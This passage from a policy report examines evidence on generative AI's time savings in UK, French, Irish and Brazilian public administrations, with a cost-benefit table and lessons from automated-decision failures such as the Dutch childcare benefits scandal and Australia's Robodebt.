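|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising reports | 12 min 37 s | 41 min 34 s | 4 | 2.5 |
| Writing emails | 7 min 30 s | 7 min 43 s | 4.3 | 4 |
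| Presentations | 10 min 47 s | 18 min 30 s | 1.5 | 5 |
| Data analysis in Excel | 25 min 1 s | 20 min 33 s | 1.5 | 2.7 |

With so few people, one slow or careless worker could change any of these results. Still, the data analysis task gives reason to be cautious about self-reports. Diary keepers thought Copilot saved them time on this task, but the users the department observed were slower than non-users and made more mistakes.

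A third British evaluation, *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (Department for Work and Pensions, 2026), did have a large comparison group. It compared survey answers from 1,716 users and 2,535 non-users. All the users worked in central offices, not in jobcentres. The department estimated that Copilot saved users 19 minutes a day, after adjusting for differences such as grade, age, job and interest in AI.

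Most of the adjustments barely changed the result, but adjusting for interest in AI raised it from 11 minutes to 19. The department measured this interest months after users got Copilot, so their answers may partly reflect how they felt about the trial. Licences had also gone to volunteers and people nominated by colleagues, and nobody had measured how the two groups worked beforehand.

The 19 minutes is the average of separate estimates for eight tasks, although the department presents it as a daily total. The estimates add up to 155 minutes a day, which is not credible when only 30% of users said that Copilot saved them more than one hour. One of the eight estimates is a saving of 19 minutes a day on scheduling meetings, a task on which the Department for Business and Trade found that Copilot wasted time. Copilot probably did not cause all of the measured difference between users and non-users.

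### Why saved minutes may not become output

The Department for Business and Trade's evaluation of Copilot found no robust evidence that the time savings had made staff more productive, and colleagues without Copilot had noticed no improvement. However, productivity was not a key aim of the evaluation, which collected little data on it, so Copilot may have raised output without anyone measuring the increase.

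Reported time savings are likely to overstate gains in output. Users who want to keep their licence have an incentive to overestimate the time they save. Even an accurate estimate covers only one task, whereas productivity depends on what a whole office produces with its staff and budget. If a benefits claim needs two hours of work but waits 30 days for a medical report, saving an official 26 minutes on the file does not shorten the claimant's wait. People benefit only if the official spends those minutes on something else that matters to them.

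At the Department for Work and Pensions, 89% of users who saved time said they used it for other work, and around 60% used it to improve the quality of their work or to plan. Some people at the Department for Business and Trade used the time to attend training or take a lunchtime walk. Better policy advice and less tired staff are benefits, but a count of completed cases would not measure them.

Managers do not seem to have noticed large gains either. *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (Esnaashari, Sippy and colleagues, 2026) reports a March 2025 survey of 3,362 public sector workers in the UK, the United States, South Africa and seven EU countries. Of those who used generative AI, 79% said it made them more productive, but only 29% said their employer now expected more of them. Many had started using AI on their own initiative, so their managers may not have known about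 it.

### Experiments and before-and-after studies

Researchers can avoid the problem of keen volunteers by choosing at random who gets AI. Marsal and Perkowski (2025) did this at the National Bank of Slovakia, where employees completed typical workplace tasks with or without generative AI. Most participants worked considerably better and faster with it, and the benefits were greatest for non-routine work. *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (Fitzpatrick, Kelly and colleagues, 2025) found that AI helped staff at the Central Bank of Ireland with a document-based task but lowered the quality of their data analysis. The small British test had similar results.

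These experiments are the best evidence that AI can improve office work. But central bank staff are unusually well educated, and a short test can't show whether AI helps an office clear its backlog sooner.

There is less evidence on work with the public. *Due Process on Hold* (2026), a paper about access to food benefits in the United States, cites a randomised trial in which chatbots helped benefits caseworkers answer factual questions, provided the chatbot was accurate. Accuracy matters because the caseworkers who most need help are the least likely to spot a wrong answer.

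A Brazilian study came closer to measuring a service outcome. *The Main Barrier to AI Adoption in the Public Sector* (Gomes, 2026) describes two internal control units in the government of the Federal District, where staff learned to use free versions of commercial AI assistants. The training drew on a 20-hour course that Gomes had designed. In the health department's unit, the average time to process a case fell by 18.2% between 2023 and 2024, from almost 18 days to less than 15. In the economic development department's unit, it fell by half, and the number of technical reports rose by 85%.

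These figures come from official records, so they don't depend on how staff felt about AI. But Gomes had no comparison group. He managed both units, taught the course and signed the report that supplied the first unit's results. The first unit also had a difficult 2023, when an overdue batch of cases forced staff to work on their days off. New management or a return to normal could explain part of the improvement.

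Estimates of how much time AI tools save software developers vary widely. In the UK, *Cross-government AI trial finds daily 56-minute time-saving per official* (Markson, 2025) reports a saving of 56 minutes a day in a trial of coding assistants with more than 1,000 technical staff. In France, according to Cunéo and colleagues, the national old-age insurance fund put the saving at between 30 minutes and two hours a week, or at most 24 minutes a day. The national health insurance fund estimated a productivity gain of 5% among 100 developers, which is about 21 minutes of a seven-hour day. Differences between the tools may explain some of the gap, but its size suggests that much of it depends on how each organisation measured the saving.

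### The French results

On Services Publics +, a French government website, people describe their experience with a public service and the office concerned replies. Since late 2023, a generative AI tool has suggested wording for these replies, which staff can change before sending. Cunéo and colleagues report that the average response time fell from 19 days to three, and that 68% of users found replies written with AI useful, compared with 57% for replies written without it.

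The second pair of figures appears to compare replies written with and without AI, but the inspectors do not explain how staff decided when to use it. If staff used AI mainly for simple messages, those replies would have been quicker and more useful anyway. The fall from 19 days to three appears to be a before-and-after comparison with no control group, so extra staff or stricter deadlines could have contributed. The figures also come from DITP, which promotes such reforms.

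*Careful use of AI in French public administrations* (Huron, 2025), an academic study, is less favourable. It lists Services Publics + among the experiments that did not have the same positive effects as a tool for handling parliamentary amendments. The two accounts may cover different periods or outcomes. A faster reply to a complaint about a late payment also does not necessarily speed up the payment.

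In Plaisir, a town west of Paris, an AI system answers calls about simple matters such as opening hours. Cunéo and colleagues write in their summary that the town hall used to miss 55% of calls and now misses 8%, but in the body of their report they put the earlier figure at 65%. They mention no comparison group on the pages with these figures.

The AI system almost certainly caused most of the improvement, because the change is so large and software can answer many calls at once. But answering a call does not necessarily solve the caller's problem. To find out whether residents benefited, the town would have to record how many got what they needed and how many had to call again or visit in person.

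Most of the other French gains are estimates from the organisations that use the tools. At the old-age insurance fund, Copilot Chat users save an estimated 20% to 30% of the time they spend on short, simple tasks. Transcription software saves the foreign ministry three hours of typing for every hour of recording. This figure is easier to believe because typing up speech is slow and the result is easy to compare. The inspectors say that French administrations rarely measure productivity gains from AI.

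### What the minutes are worth

A rough calculation shows how much depends on whether people use the saved time well. It assumes 1,000 office staff with Copilot licences, each working 220 days a year. The Government Digital Service's estimate of 26 minutes saved a day, applied only to the 80% of licence holders who were active, gives an average of 21 minutes per licence. The cautious case uses 9 minutes, the figure if people who did not answer its survey saved nothing.

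The other inputs are assumptions. Staff cost £30 an hour including pensions and other employer costs, a licence costs £300 a year, checking AI output takes up a fifth of the time saved, and each person spends five hours a year on training.

| Step | 21 minutes a day | 9 minutes a day |
|---|---|---|
| Time saved in a year | 77,000 hours | 33,000 hours |
| After checking | 61,600 hours | 26,400 hours |
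| After training | 56,600 hours | 21,400 hours |
| Value at £30 an hour | £1,698,000 | £642,000 |
| Licences | −£300,000 | −£300,000 |
| Net value | £1,398,000 | £342,000 |

The remaining time equals about 35 full-time posts in the first case and about 13 in the second. On these assumptions, a licence pays for itself if it saves just over five minutes a day before deducting the time spent checking. This low threshold would be even lower for the French state assistant, whose computing capacity costs about €30 a year per active user.

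But the table counts every saved minute as useful work. If only half the time left after checking is used productively, the net value falls to £474,000 in the first case and becomes a loss of £54,000 in the second. Saved time also reduces a department's spending only if the department cuts posts, overtime or outside contracts. That is hard to do when the time, though equal to 35 posts, is spread in small amounts across 1,000 people.

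The calculation also leaves out the effects of mistakes that people miss when checking. At the Department for Business and Trade, 22% of diary keepers had noticed Copilot presenting false or misleading information as fact, while 43% had not, either because there was none or because they missed it.

### When automated decisions go wrong

The worst failures of automation in government involved systems that helped decide who owed money or should be investigated. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters, mostly during the 2010s. It demanded repayment of entire benefits, often tens of thousands of euros, over errors as small as a missing signature. Many families fell into debt and some lost their homes. The government resigned in January 2021, after a parliamentary inquiry described an "unprecedented injustice".

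From 2013, the tax authority used a risk model trained on past cases to select applications for checking. One factor was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Officials reviewed the selected files but did not learn why the model had given a family a high score, so their review offered little protection. The model caused only part of the scandal, because the authority's harsh repayment rules would also have ruined parents whom officials had selected by hand.

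Cunéo and colleagues link the government's resignation to SyRI, but SyRI was a different Dutch system. It combined data from several public bodies to flag possible fraud. A court in The Hague stopped its use in February 2020 because the system was too opaque to justify intruding on people's private lives.

Australia's Robodebt scheme used simple averaging, not AI, to calculate welfare debts. It took a person's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months and then lost her job would seem to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those when she was rightly claiming benefits. The government demanded money back from hundreds of thousands of people and left them to prove that the calculation was wrong, before conceding in 2019 that the method was unlawful.

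A drafting assistant may instead invent a fact, omit something important or expose confidential data, but a careful official can correct a draft before it affects anyone. Robodebt repeated one error across a whole population, and the people affected had to find it themselves. Spain's MeQA system, which the inspectors also list as a failure, made repeated errors about the authorisation of medicines. Spain took it offline within hours, whereas the Dutch and Australian schemes ran for years.

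A system meant only to assist officials can end up deciding cases. If an assistant summarises a disability claim and omits a medical report, it may in effect decide the claim. Officials may also start asking a chatbot whose need is greatest. *Street-Level AI* (2025) describes a test in which language models ranked homeless households by their need for help. The rankings had almost no correlation with established scoring systems, and predicted caseworkers' actual decisions less well than those systems did. Caseworkers can be wrong too, but speed alone would not justify replacing their judgement with rankings like these.

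### The cost of adopting slowly

A government that provides no AI assistant probably loses several minutes a day for each office worker who writes and summarises a lot. The experiments make it fairly certain that there is some benefit, but it could easily be half or double any single estimate. The Copilot trials tested the tool as it was in late 2024 and early 2025. Models have improved greatly since, so the poor results on spreadsheets may be out of date, and governments may now lose more by waiting.

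Governments that are slow to adopt AI still get some of that benefit, because many of their staff use it anyway. Among the 568 respondents in the EU countries that Esnaashari and colleagues surveyed, 65% had used generative AI at work, while only 19% said their organisation had adopted AI. These respondents came from an online panel and were mostly under 40, so actual use is probably lower. But where staff already use free chatbots, an official assistant saves less additional time than the trials suggest. Its main advantage may be that staff stop putting confidential data into unapproved tools.

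Delaying adoption could do more harm in narrow tasks that staff repeat thousands of times. Cunéo and colleagues report that Extract, a specialised British government tool, cuts the time to process a planning document from an hour or more to three minutes. Typing up recordings and answering routine calls are similar tasks. Residents notice every day when a town misses over half its calls, and Plaisir's experience is a good reason to try an AI call-answering system even without a controlled study.

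There is hardly any evidence that slow AI adoption harms teaching, nursing or policing, which employ far more people than head offices do. For decisions about benefits, fraud or child protection, adopting AI slowly may even save money, since one bad system can cost more than years of time savings are worth.

Economists disagree widely about how much AI will raise productivity overall. Cunéo and colleagues cite an estimate by Daron Acemoğlu that AI will add 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth over a decade, and a median estimate of 0.68 points a year from work for the French AI commission. If the same rates applied to government, a country two years behind in adopting AI would be 0.14% less productive on the first estimate and 1.4% less productive on the second.

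Governments could narrow this range with the trials they already run. The Department for Business and Trade gave about 300 of its Copilot licences to randomly chosen staff. If it had compared their work with that of similar colleagues who did not receive a licence, it could have measured Copilot's effect on their output instead of asking them to estimate it.
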